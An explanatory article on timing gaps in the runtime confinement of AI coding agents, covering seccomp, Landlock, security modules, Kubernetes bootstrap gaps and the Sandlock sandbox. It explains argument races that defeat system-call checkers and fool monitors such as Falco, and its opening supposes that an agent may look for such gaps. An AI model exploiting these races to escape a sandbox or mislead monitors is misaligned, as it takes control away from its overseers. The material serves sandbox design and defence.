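# Startup and enrollment windows in the runtime confinement of AI agents

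## Confinement and the moment it begins

Confinement, in computing, means limiting what a program can read, change or reach, using rules enforced from outside its control. Browsers confine the code that draws a web page, phones confine apps, and cloud providers confine each customer's programs so that they cannot access another customer's data. Developers now use the same techniques on AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files and use the network. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandbox for such agents, Wang and Zheng (2026) explain that agents need confinement because they routinely execute code that no human has reviewed, including commands the model has just written and scripts fetched from the internet.

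A program relies on other software to attach its confinement rules, which may happen only after the program has started running. Even when a check happens on time, the thing it checked may change before anyone acts on the result. Ordinary software has always had gaps like these, but an AI agent, unlike most programs, may look for them.

### Processes, system calls and open files

A process is a running program together with its memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware, and every process on the machine depends on it. A process can calculate within its own memory, but to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it must make a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Most confinement on Linux takes effect when a process makes a system call.

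Starting a program on Linux usually takes two system calls. The first, fork, creates a near-copy of the calling process, called the child. The second, exec, replaces the program the child is running with a new one, but the child remains the same process and keeps many of its attributes. Between the two calls, the child still executes its parent's code, so this is a natural time to apply restrictions, before the new program has run any instructions. If every restriction is in force by the time of exec, the new program never runs unconfined.

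When a process opens a file or a network connection, the kernel returns a small number, called a file descriptor, that the process uses for each read and write. The kernel checks permissions mainly at the opening, so a rule that arrives later often leaves the descriptor usable, although some security modules check again at later use. A child process receives copies of its parent's descriptors at fork, and they survive exec unless marked to close. A process that spends five milliseconds without a file rule could therefore open a file in that time and hold it open for hours.

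### What seccomp, security modules and containers restrict

Seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make. A small filter in the kernel checks each call's number and arguments and returns an action, such as allowing the call, failing it with an error or killing the process. The filter cannot follow pointers, so when a process asks to open a file, the filter cannot read the file's name, which is stored elsewhere in the process's memory. Child processes inherit the filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system call filtering is a tool for people who build sandboxes and "isn't a sandbox" itself.

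A Linux Security Module (LSM) approves or refuses operations on particular objects, such as one file or one socket (an endpoint for communication). It can treat two files differently, whereas a seccomp filter cannot tell them apart by name. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes the common framework, in which the kernel calls the module at critical points in its code and keeps extra fields for security information in its records of processes, files and sockets. The framework provides no protection without modules and their rules. SELinux and AppArmor enforce comprehensive policies, and *Linux Security Module Usage*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists them alongside Smack and Tomoyo. A newer module, Landlock, lets an ordinary process restrict itself.

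A container restricts what a group of processes can see and use of a machine. The processes typically see their own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and the kernel can cap their memory and processor time. Linux has no single container object, so a program called a container runtime assembles one step by step from several kernel features, usually adding a seccomp filter and often an LSM profile. All ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's guide to isolating its coding agent Claude Code, ranks a virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it covers.

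Larger installations run containers across a group of machines called a cluster, and often manage them with software called Kubernetes. The smallest unit Kubernetes starts is a pod, which is one or more containers that run on the same machine and share a network address. Requests to create pods go to a component called the API server, which can check them against admission policies. For example, a policy might reject any container that requests full privileges over its host.

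### Which parts of an agent the rules cover

A language model can propose a command but cannot execute it, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain of OpenAI's models in *From model to agent*. Ordinary software, called the agent harness, takes the proposal, has the command run and returns the output to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness runs on the user's machine and sends HTTP requests to a server to query the model. The model usually runs in a data centre, where no filter on the user's laptop can restrict it. A user can point Codex at a different server, including one on the same laptop, but a model on the laptop would still normally run in its own process.

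The rules cover the harness and the programs it launches, and often only some of those programs. The Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool. It does not apply to tools from MCP servers (separate programs that offer a model extra tools through a common protocol), which Bolin leaves to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox similarly covers only shell commands and their child processes. Its file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands set to run automatically at certain events) run directly on the host, and Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or a separate wrapper program for confining the whole harness. In the hosted service that Xu and colleagues describe, OpenAI runs the loop itself and forwards only the commands to a container. None of these arrangements stops the harness from sending prompts and file contents to the model's provider, since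 the model needs them to work.

A model acts on the machine only through the tools that the harness runs for it, so it cannot use a gap in confinement that closed before its first request, though a hook or malicious package running at the time might have. Where the sandbox wraps each command separately, confinement starts again with every command. Wang and Zheng estimate that a single agent task may launch programs dozens of times per minute. With such a sandbox, an agent goes through startup far more often than a web server that restarts once a month.

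### The reference monitor

The requirement that enforcement have no gaps is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run their own programs. A command launched by an agent is in much the same position. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, must be small enough to analyze and test completely, and "must always be invoked".

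Anderson also argued that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III could not serve as part of the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to analyse.

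That example concerns a processor mode, but the same argument applies to time. A requirement that must always hold must hold from the first millisecond of a process. If code runs before the monitor covers it, the checks are suspended during that interval, and the code is part of the security apparatus even if nobody planned it that way. An interval without full confinement is therefore tolerable if the only code that runs in it is small, trusted and safe from tampering.

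Sandlock's design fits the test fairly well. After fork, the child process waits to call exec until the supervising process has attached, so the interval exists but no user code runs in it. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design proposal for admission policies stored in files, applies a similar rule to whole clusters by making it a goal that those policies be active before the API server handles any request.

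### Four kinds of gap on one timeline

A startup window is the time from when a process starts running until the last of its intended restrictions takes effect. These restrictions tend to take effect one after another, so a process may already have its private file tree but still lack its seccomp filter.

When a separate component enforces the rules, the enrollment window is the time between a workload's creation and the point when that component has determined which rules apply to it. Kubernetes, for example, relies on a network plugin to enforce network rules. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod created before the plugin has finished handling a new policy may start unprotected, and the plugin isolates it later. This can happen even when the container runtime works correctly.

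A bootstrap gap is the time after a system starts accepting work but before it loads its own policies. The term appears in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*. Administrators ordinarily create admission policies through the API server, so the server has to be running before the first policy can exist. Any request that arrives during the gap is not checked against the missing policy. Kubernetes (2026), introducing the file-based alternative, warned that the gap can be significant when administrators restore a cluster from a backup.

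In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, the rule is in force and the check happens, but the thing checked can change before it is used. In the standard example, a program checks that a user may write to a named file, then opens the file by name after the name has come to refer to a different file. Seccomp filters avoid this flaw because they are not allowed to follow pointers, so they cannot base a decision on a file name that another thread might rewrite after the check.

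The table lists these gaps in the order an agent running on a cluster would encounter them. On a laptop, the second moment does not occur, and often the third does not either.

| Moment | What starts | What should already be in place | Gap that can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine boot | The kernel, then system services | LSM rules and security software | Bootstrap gap, if services start before the machine's rules load |
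| Cluster start | The API server | Admission policies | Bootstrap gap for every request in the interval |
| Container creation | The pod's first processes | Private file tree, seccomp filter, LSM profile, network rules | Startup window in the container; enrollment window at the network plugin or a monitoring program |
| Harness start | The harness, its MCP servers and hooks | The user's settings and any sandbox around the harness | Startup window, if the harness acts before its restrictions are ready |
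| First command chosen by the model | A shell command and its children | The per-command sandbox | Startup window, again at each later command |

TOCTOU races have no separate row because they can occur wherever a check precedes an action. An exposure can also outlast the gap that caused it. If the API server accepts a pod with excessive privileges during a bootstrap gap, the pod still has them when the model issues its first command, perhaps days later.

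### Wrong rules and kernel bugs

Many confinement failures have nothing to do with timing. One way to identify them is to ask whether the process could still have done the harm if every rule had applied from the first instant and nothing had changed between each check and the use of what was checked. If so, timing was not the cause.

Confinement often fails because of the rule itself. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. A command can therefore read a private key from a directory nobody thought to deny without breaking any rule, and loading the same rule earlier would not prevent this. Network rules can have the same problem. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can open a path for data to leave.

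A kernel bug causes a different kind of failure, in which the rule is correct and in force but the kernel does not enforce it. A seccomp filter reduces the risk by blocking system calls that a program never needs, but the remaining calls still run kernel code that may contain flaws. Wang and Zheng treat the host's kernel as trusted and place its vulnerabilities outside the scope of their design. Anyone unwilling to trust the host's kernel gains more from a virtual machine, which has a separate kernel, than from any change in when the rules take effect.

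The categories overlap because a kernel or container runtime can itself contain a TOCTOU race, which is both a bug and a timing gap. In such cases, the fix is a fair guide to how the flaw should be classified. If the developers fixed it by changing the order of events, or by making the check and the action inseparable, it was a timing gap, whichever program contained it.

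## Checks overtaken by changes before the action

A time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race can defeat even confinement that was fully in place before the program ran its first instruction. These races have long been a problem at system calls, where many sandboxes have placed their own checker between the program and the kernel.

### Two reads of the same memory

When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer, the address in the program's own memory where the file's name is stored. A checker that needs the name follows the pointer to read it. If the checker approves the call, the kernel follows the same pointer and reads the name again. The kernel has no record of what the checker read, so it uses whatever file name is there at that moment, even if the name has changed since the check.

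The thread that made the call cannot change the name, because it is waiting for the call to finish, but other threads can. A thread is one stream of execution within a process, and threads in the same process share memory and may run at the same time. Two processes may also share a region of memory, and debugging interfaces let one process write into another's memory. If another thread or process changes the name after the checker reads it but before the kernel does, the checker approves one file and the kernel opens another. The program then holds a working file descriptor for a file that the policy forbids.

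Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), calls this an argument race and explains why it affects only some arguments. A program passes plain numbers, such as descriptors and flags, in processor registers, which the kernel copies as soon as the call begins. A file name or network address stays in the program's memory until the code for that system call copies it just before use, so it can still change after the check.

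### Janus and other system call wrappers

Garfinkel's paper is about Janus, a sandbox whose kernel module paused each sensitive system call while a program outside the kernel checked it against a policy. This technique is called system call interposition, and tools that use it are often called wrappers. It appealed to sandbox builders because nearly everything a program does to files and networks passes through system calls. The paper describes mistakes the Janus team made over several rewrites, including argument races.

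Some of the others left the argument unchanged. A symbolic link is a file-system entry that redirects to another file, and a second process could repoint the link after Janus had approved its name. Container runtimes have had similar trouble with links while building a container's file tree. Threads that share a working directory could change what a relative file name meant. They could also close a descriptor and reuse its number for something else, so even an argument in a register is only partly safe, because what it refers to can change even though its value cannot.

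Janus also had the same problem over a longer interval. It recorded each network socket's protocol when the program created the socket and relied on that record later. The team had overlooked a system call that reassigns descriptor numbers, so a program could make the record outdated and bypass some rules. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had read it, but the mistake remained for years until a rewrite. The team fixed it by having Janus get the protocol from the kernel at the time of the decision.

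Partial remedies tended to fail. Drawing on his team's experience, Garfinkel describes three attempts to restrict symbolic links and finds a way around each. Resolving a name to its final form before checking it also failed, because another process could change the resolved path before the kernel used it. He attributes the problem to concurrency, since other code keeps running between the check and the action. At the time of the paper, Janus did not support multithreaded programs.

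Garfinkel had a working fix for argument races. The Janus module copied file names and addresses into kernel memory before the check and pointed the system call at the copy, so the policy program and the kernel both read text that no untrusted process could alter. The copying code made up about a quarter of the module, which was well under 2,000 lines long. Because system calls could now take their arguments from kernel memory, an error in the module might have exposed that memory to the confined program. Earlier versions of Janus had put the copy in a read-only region of the program's own memory, but they then had to check every call that could make the region writable. Garfinkel also thought forbidding shared memory was viable for many applications, since relatively few Linux programs used threads in 2003. Today such a ban would rule out much ordinary software.

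Four years later, Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), demonstrated attacks on three existing wrapper systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. The consequences included gaining extra privileges and escaping the audit log. In his summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson blames the old assumption that a system call is atomic, meaning that it happens in one indivisible step. He found the race trivial to construct on both single-processor and multiprocessor machines. The affected vendors had at least six months' notice, and some had many years'.

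Watson concluded that system call wrappers are a bad idea unless someone rewrites the operating system around message passing, in which a program sends its request as a self-contained message. He recommended security frameworks built into the kernel, including LSM. Garfinkel's fix is also a reason to build checks into the kernel, since a sandbox that moves every argument into kernel memory before checking it already does part of the kernel's job.

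### What a seccomp filter can read

Seccomp filters also run before the kernel carries out a system call, but because they cannot follow pointers, they check only the argument values in the registers. The kernel has already copied those values, so no thread can change them between the check and the call.

This safety limits the policies a filter can express. A filter can stop a program from creating a certain type of network socket, because the type is a number, but it cannot permit connections to one address and refuse another, because the program passes the address through a pointer. Newer versions of a system call sometimes put information where a filter cannot read it. The clone call, which creates processes and threads, takes its flags in a register, but clone3 takes them in a structure in memory, so a filter can distinguish a new thread from a new process only in the older call. A filter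 can also read a descriptor number, such as 7, but cannot find out what it refers to.

### Checks on the kernel's own objects

An LSM check comes later in the call. According to *Linux Security Module Framework*, the kernel finds the resource, checks for errors, applies the ordinary Unix permissions, and then calls the module just before it accesses the object. By then the kernel has turned the file name into its own internal record of a file, and the module bases its decision on that record. Another thread can still rewrite the name in the program's memory, but this no longer affects which file the kernel opens.

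In *Linux Security Modules: General Security Support for the Linux Kernel*, Wright and colleagues (2002) reject checks at the system call interface because they are not free of races, may duplicate the kernel's work and may lack the context that a decision needs. The appeal of that approach was that developers could intercept calls without modifying the kernel's code. Duplicating the kernel's work had also caused trouble for Janus, whose first attempt to resolve file names outside the kernel overlooked several special cases. The Janus team eventually called the kernel's own function instead.

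It is harder to be sure that checks inside the kernel cover every operation. A wrapper intercepts calls at one entry point, while LSM hooks (the points where the kernel calls a security module) are spread through the code wherever it accesses an object, and a missing hook leaves an operation unchecked. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) write in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that checks inside the kernel offer better security and performance than interposition, but that the placement of the hooks is harder to verify. They built tools to help verify it. In terms of Anderson's reference monitor, LSM makes it easier to check the right object but harder to show that the check always happens.

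Landlock also applies its rules to kernel objects, leaving the filtering of system call arguments to seccomp, as Salaün (2025) explains in *Landlock LSM*. Landlock ties access rights to a file descriptor when a process opens the file. The rights stay with the descriptor even if the process passes it to another process that Landlock does not confine.

Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks can mostly only refuse operations. The kernel usually does not consult a module about an operation it is already going to deny, so a module generally cannot let a container do something the kernel forbids. Landlock rules also cannot, by design, communicate with programs outside the kernel, so a sandbox cannot use them to hold a call while another program decides whether to allow it.

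### Seccomp user notification

Since Linux 5.0, a seccomp filter has been able to hand a system call to another process. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* calls the filtered thread the target and the other process the supervisor. When the target makes a call that the filter has marked, the kernel suspends the thread without executing the call and sends the supervisor a notification with the call's number and register values. A supervisor with enough privilege can then read the target's memory to find the file name or address, which the filter cannot do.

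The supervisor can supply a result, often after performing the operation itself for the target, in which case the kernel never executes the original call. Since Linux 5.5, it can instead tell the kernel to continue with the call.

Letting the call continue brings back the argument race. The kernel executes the original call with its original pointers, and another thread may have rewritten the memory they point to while the target was waiting. The Linux manual page therefore warns that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". Kerrisk (2020), in *For review*, circulated an early draft without this warning. It described continuing a call after "having verified that the system call is acceptable", a check that the race can invalidate. In the current page, the supervisor decides only that it does not need to emulate the call.

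The Linux kernel documentation advises a supervisor to copy all the arguments it needs into its own memory before making any policy decision, so that it judges one consistent version. Letting the call continue is still unsafe, because the kernel will read the arguments from the target's memory, which may have changed since the supervisor copied them. The copy protects against this race only if the supervisor also uses it to carry out the operation itself.

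A supervisor may also read the wrong process's memory. If the target dies just before the read, the kernel may give its process ID to an unrelated process. If a signal interrupts the call, the target can continue running and reuse the memory that held the file name, so the supervisor acts on arbitrary bytes. Supervisors can check with the kernel whether a notification is still valid. According to the manual page, they must do so after every read of the target's memory and before using what they read, and writing into that memory is never safe.

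A newer option automatically restarts an interrupted call if the supervisor has not yet received the notification. The code that handled the signal may have changed the arguments before the restart. According to the kernel documentation, the supervisor must therefore authorise the restarted call afresh, and the option does not prevent TOCTOU races.

User notification remains sound for its original purpose, which is to let a more privileged process do something for a less privileged one that the kernel would otherwise refuse. In the manual page's example, a container manager examines a container's request to mount a disk's file system, then mounts it because the container lacks the privilege to do so. If the container asks for something it could do alone, such as mounting a temporary file system held in memory, the manager can let the call continue, because the kernel will apply its usual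 permission checks to whatever arguments it reads. A supervisor should continue a call only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block any unsafe version of it.

### How Sandlock handles arguments

Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's agent sandbox, uses user notification to enforce network policy, which the manual page appears to forbid. Wang and Zheng say they designed its argument handling to guard against the hazards Garfinkel catalogued. The method depends on the kind of argument.

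Sandlock leaves fixed rules about file paths to Landlock, where the kernel applies them to objects. Sandlock also lets a developer supply a callback, a function that runs when the confined program makes certain system calls. The callback can allow or refuse the call, or tighten the policy. It never receives file paths, so a developer cannot write a rule that depends on an unreliable reading of a path. The callback can still forbid a path for the rest of the run, which Sandlock treats as a change to the policy.

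Landlock can also handle network rules that concern only TCP ports. The supervisor enforces rules that name a particular host. It copies the destination address from the child's memory once and checks that copy. It then duplicates the child's socket and connects it to the checked address itself. Because the supervisor never tells the kernel to continue the original call, the kernel doesn't read the address from the child's memory again. The supervisor handles outgoing messages the same way. It also checks before and after each read that the notification is still valid.

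Host names could cause a similar problem, because a name may resolve to one address when a sandbox checks it and to another when the program connects. Sandlock resolves each allowed name once when the sandbox starts and keeps the result.

Exec needs another method because it replaces the program inside the calling process, which a supervisor cannot do from outside. The call has to continue, and the kernel will read the arguments again. Before Sandlock reads a command's arguments for the callback, it pauses every thread and process that could share the child's memory. It finds them through the kernel's process list and its own index. It also traces the calls that create new threads and processes, so that it can register each new task before the task runs any user code. If Sandlock cannot do this, for example because Yama, a security module that restricts debugging, blocks the interface it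 needs, it fails closed by refusing the exec with a permission error.

The network method is more convincing because it depends only on the kernel never rereading the address. The exec method works only if Sandlock finds every task that can write to the memory, which can go wrong in more ways. Wang and Zheng limit the damage by treating a command's arguments as a signal rather than a security boundary, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. A misreading would still matter if a developer's callback cuts off the network only when it recognises a particular command.

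Mediation adds a delay to each network message. Wang and Zheng measured a 256-byte request and its reply with both ends sandboxed, and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That 35-microsecond increase covers the whole exchange, so the delay per message is presumably shorter. The slowest 1 percent of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds, up from 33. Docker's median was 19 microseconds, because it leaves established connections to the kernel. A request to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so the added delay would be negligible there. It would add up for a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a nearby machine.

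Creating processes also takes longer. Starting 1,000 sandboxed workers took about 530 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng attribute most of this time to the tracing that registers new processes for the callback. But turning the callback off raised the rate of process creation by only about 30 percent, which suggests that other work takes much of the time.

Sandlock's confinement was tested with ten checks, each with a fixed correct answer of allow or deny. Four covered reading and writing files inside and outside the permitted area, two covered connections to permitted and forbidden hosts, two covered whether one stage of a pipeline could read a directory granted only to its neighbour, and two exceeded the limits on processes and memory. Sandlock gave the correct result in all ten. However, none of the checks has a second thread changing an argument while the supervisor examines it, and even if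 one did, a single trial could miss a race that succeeds only occasionally. The results are therefore evidence that Sandlock enforces its ordinary rules, but the case that it resists races rests on its design.

### Monitors that watch without blocking

Some security tools record system calls and raise alerts without blocking any calls. A race against such a tool gives the program no new access, but it can make the record wrong. Garfinkel thought intrusion detectors were in some ways at a disadvantage because, unlike sandboxes, they usually cannot refuse a call that would make later ones hard to interpret.

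Falco, an open-source monitor that checks activity on a machine against a set of rules, has had two documented flaws of this kind. *CVE-2021-33505*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that a local user could evade detection by running a program that altered the arguments of system calls in progress. The flaw affected versions through 0.28.1, and the developers fixed it in 0.29.1.

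Falco's developers had to return to the problem in 2022. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-17784* (2022), Falco read certain arguments from the program's memory as the call was finishing. The kernel had already used them by then, so the program could change them before Falco read them. In version 0.31.1, Falco (2022) added the necessary arguments to the record made at the start of the call and described the tool as "more resilient" to such attacks.

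When a call starts, the kernel has not yet copied its arguments, so a program may still change one after the monitor records it. A reading taken at the start or end of the call may not match what the kernel used. Falco 0.42.0 stopped sending a separate event for the start of each call, which sped up monitored workloads by up to 20 percent. It still captures the start of a few selected calls internally to mitigate this race.

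*Secure Tracing and Race Conditions*, part of Aqua Security's documentation for a similar monitor called Tracee, acknowledges that the tool could report one command while the kernel executes another. It recommends comparing system call events with events recorded at LSM hooks, where the kernel makes its security checks and a program has much less opportunity to mislead the monitor. If the two events name different programs, this suggests that something changed the argument between the system call event and the hook.

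## Restrictions a process applies to itself: seccomp and Landlock

An ordinary process can install a seccomp filter or a set of Landlock rules on itself without an administrator's help, but it can't use either mechanism to restrict another process that is already running. To confine untrusted code, a launcher must therefore have the new process restrict itself before that code runs, usually between fork and exec.

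A program can also start normally and restrict itself later. Sandlock, by Wang and Zheng, supports both approaches. An agent harness that restricts itself later can read its settings first, then give up file and network access it no longer needs. The startup window lasts from exec until that point, and the danger depends on what else has started by then. Any hook or MCP server the harness has already launched keeps its full access, because only children created afterwards inherit the restrictions. A harness that confines itself also gets only Sandlock's Landlock rules, because the supervisor has to run in a separate parent process.

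### The steps between fork and exec

The child first gives up the right to gain privileges. On Linux, exec can give a program more privileges than the process that launched it. A setuid program, for example, runs as the file's owner, often root (the administrator), no matter who starts it. Seccomp filters survive exec, so without a safeguard an ordinary user could install a misleading filter and start a setuid program under it. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* gives the example of a filter that blocks the program's attempt to stop being root but reports success. The program would then continue as root while running code meant to run as an ordinary user.

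The kernel therefore accepts a filter only from a process that has administrative privilege or has set a flag called no_new_privs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, once the flag is set, an exec call cannot grant the power to do anything the process could not have done without that call. Setuid programs still run, but as the user who started them. Neither the process nor its descendants can clear the flag.

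The flag affects only exec. A process that already has enough privilege can still change its user identity directly, and any process can still receive open file descriptors from another over a socket. Some security modules tighten a program's restrictions at exec, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that they might not do so when the flag is set.

Landlock comes next, and it also requires either no_new_privs or administrative privilege. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process first lists the kinds of action to control, such as writing files or connecting to TCP ports. It then adds rules that permit some of those actions beneath a particular directory or on a particular port. A final call puts the rules in force, after which the kernel denies every listed action that no rule permits but does not restrict unlisted kinds of action. A process under Landlock file rules also can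 no longer mount file systems, so a launcher that gives the child a private file tree must build the tree before this step.

The seccomp filter goes last because a strict filter would block the calls that set up Landlock. A filter installed first would have to allow those calls for as long as the process ran. The filter must still permit exec, and the Landlock rules must let the process read and execute the new program and its libraries.

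The permissions a seccomp filter grants for launching a program remain after the launch. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect in runc, a program that starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes. Because runc installs its filter before exec, the filter commonly allows exec for the container's whole life, even when the application never needs to launch another program. Without no_new_privs, runc must also install the filter before it drops its own privileges, so the filter has to allow the calls that drop them.

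### What child processes inherit

A child process starts with its parent's seccomp filters and Landlock rules, and both survive exec. A process can add restrictions but has no general way to remove them. If it has several seccomp filters, the kernel runs them all on every system call and applies the result with the highest precedence, so a later filter cannot allow a call that an earlier one denies. Landlock works in layers, and the kernel permits an action only if every layer grants it. A thread can have at most 16 layers. Adding another fails with an error, so a launcher nested inside other sandboxes needs to check that its own restriction succeeded.

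Through inheritance, the rules on an agent's shell command also cover any compiler, package manager or test runner the command starts. They do not cover a service already running outside the sandbox. If a confined process can connect to such a service, the service may act for it with wider permissions.

Landlock gained control over these connections in stages. Most versions of its interface add something that a process can restrict. Version 6 can block connections to outside programs through abstract sockets, which are local endpoints with no name in the file system. Version 9 can also block connections through local sockets that have a file name. Linux man-pages' *landlock*, which covers the first six versions, advises programs to query the kernel for the Landlock interface version instead of relying on the kernel's version number, because distributors sometimes add newer features to older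 kernels.

### Files and connections opened earlier

Landlock sets a descriptor's rights when the process opens a file or directory, so its file rules do not apply to those opened before the process restricted itself. A process can hold two descriptors with different rights for the same file, one opened before the restriction and one after. Similarly, when Landlock limits which local sockets a process may contact, the process can still send messages over a socket it connected earlier. A seccomp filter does little to restrict use of these earlier descriptors, because it can read only a descriptor's number.

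Nearly every program inherits descriptors for standard input, output and error, which may lead to the user's terminal. Landlock can restrict the commands a process sends to devices, but only on devices opened after the rules took effect. Some of these commands have traditionally let a process control others on the same terminal. Modern kernels reserve them for privileged processes, although an administrator can relax this restriction for one of these commands. For older systems, Salaün recommends closing inherited terminal descriptors or reopening them under the new rules.

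The general remedy is for the launcher to mark descriptors to close at exec, or for the child to close everything the new program does not need. This matters for a harness because it may hold open a connection to the model's provider or a session log, and a command the model chose should not normally receive either.

Developers sometimes leave a descriptor open on purpose. Chromium's *OSX Sandboxing Design*, an older document from the open-source project behind Chrome, notes that files opened before the macOS sandbox takes effect stay usable afterwards. The design relied on this, so each process acquired what it needed and then cut off further access. A process could keep one necessary file without any rule that let it open others, which in effect made its open descriptors part of the policy.

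### Threads already running

By default, both mechanisms restrict only the thread that makes the call and any threads and processes it creates later. Other existing threads stay unrestricted. Because threads in a process share memory, an attacker who controls the restricted thread may be able to make an unrestricted one act for it, as *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) points out. For example, the attacker could corrupt data that the unrestricted thread is about to use.

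A launcher that restricts the child between fork and exec avoids this problem, because fork copies only the calling thread, so the child starts with just one. A program that restricts itself later may already have several threads. Go programs always do, because Go starts extra threads before the programmer's code runs.

Seccomp's TSYNC flag applies a new filter to every thread in the process. If one thread cannot take the filter, the kernel attaches it to none of them and returns that thread's ID. This happens if another thread has installed its own filters, so that its list of filters has diverged from the caller's.

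Until 2026, Landlock had no equivalent of seccomp's option to restrict all of a process's threads with one call. Go programs relied on a library that interrupted each thread with a signal and made it issue the same restricting call. This put each thread in its own Landlock domain, the kernel's record of the rules that apply to it. When Landlock gained the ability to block signals between domains, this method could prevent a program's threads from signaling one another. Landlock's developers have since exempted threads of the same process from that rule.

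Günther Noack wrote a more direct solution, a TSYNC flag for Landlock, which arrived with version 8 of the interface. Landlock's maintainer, Salaün (2026), accepted it for Linux 7.0 in February in a mailing-list message titled *Landlock multithreaded enforcement*.

To update the threads, the kernel makes each thread it finds wait, then searches for threads created in the meantime, and repeats this until it finds no more. A waiting thread cannot create another, so the search ends. Each thread prepares its new security record, and once all are ready, they switch to the new records together. If any preparation fails, none of the threads switches. According to Noack's notes, a memory shortage is the only remaining cause of failure.

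The two flags behave differently when threads already have separate restrictions. Seccomp does not synchronise them, while Landlock replaces the other threads' domains with the caller's. A thread that had set stricter rules for itself could apparently lose them, which would be an exception to the principle that Landlock restrictions only accumulate. The loss of protection is probably small, because rules on one thread offer little protection when other threads can write to the same memory.

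According to the Landlock documentation, on interface versions below 8 the restricting call covers the whole process only if the process has a single thread. The same is true on newer versions if the programmer omits the flag that applies the restriction to all threads. The documentation's sample code drops this flag on older kernels and continues, so a multithreaded program that copied it would leave its other threads unconfined without receiving an error. Such a program needs to restrict itself before creating threads, or restrict each thread separately.

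### How Sandlock starts a command

Sandlock follows the same order when it wraps a command. After fork, the child applies its Landlock rules and then installs a seccomp filter. The filter blocks some system calls, lets others proceed and refers the rest to a supervisor in the parent process. Installing the filter produces a file descriptor through which the supervisor receives the referred calls. The child waits until the parent signals that the supervisor has attached to that descriptor, and then calls exec.

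The seccomp part has a second safeguard. If a filter refers a call to a supervisor and none is attached, the kernel returns an error instead of carrying out the call. The wait keeps the command from starting while the rules are only half working. The kernel's default also applies later, so if the supervisor crashes and its descriptor closes, referred calls fail rather than go through unchecked.

Sandlock will not run if the kernel's Landlock interface is older than version 6, which first appeared in Linux 6.12. Version 1 supplied the file rules, version 4 the TCP port rules, and version 6 the limits on signals and abstract sockets. For applications in general, the Landlock documentation instead encourages developers to apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports, and its sample program continues without Landlock if the kernel lacks it.

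The right choice depends on the program's purpose. For a document viewer that confines itself as a precaution, partial protection is better than none, and users would object if it refused to open files. An agent sandbox is meant to run code that no one has reviewed, and its user may have approved that code only because of the sandbox. If the sandbox continued with fewer rules, the user would underestimate the risk.

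A kernel that meets the version 6 minimum may still lack the thread flag, which needs version 8. Sandlock's wrapped commands do not need the flag because they begin with one thread. Wang and Zheng tested on Linux 6.18, which provides version 7, so a multithreaded harness confining itself on that machine could not have used the flag to confine all its threads at once.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead by timing a trivial command that prints text, taking the median of 20 runs on a six-core workstation. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, during which the command's own code does not run. Most of that time went to building the Landlock rules and setting up the seccomp descriptor. The whole run took about 6 milliseconds, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long. If an agent ran 60 such commands a minute, Sandlock would add about a third of a second, while starting a Docker container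 for each command would take around 16 seconds.

### Permissions that only startup needs

When a web server starts, it reads its configuration, opens its listening port and launches worker processes. It then answers requests for perhaps months. A single filter installed before exec must allow everything either period requires. Even so, *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) reports that most production applications install one overly permissive filter at startup and rarely change it.

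*Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) measured what a second, stricter filter could remove. A person who knows the program marks the function where it begins to serve requests. Software then analyses the source code to find every system call the program can still reach from there, and a filter installed at that point blocks the others. The paper compared this with library debloating, which removes only the calls that a program never needs. The table shows how many of the kernel's 333 system calls remained available.

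| Server | After library debloating | While serving requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 |
| Apache | 105 | 79 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 |
| Bind | 127 | 85 |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 |
| Redis | 90 | 82 |

The reduction ranges from a third for Bind to 7 percent for Nginx, but the raw count is a poor measure of security because some calls are far more useful to an attacker than others. Ghavamnia and colleagues chose 17 critical calls and counted how many each method removed across the six servers. Library debloating removed 35 and the phase-specific filters removed 53. Only the phase-specific filters removed exec from Nginx and Apache, which use it while starting but not while serving.

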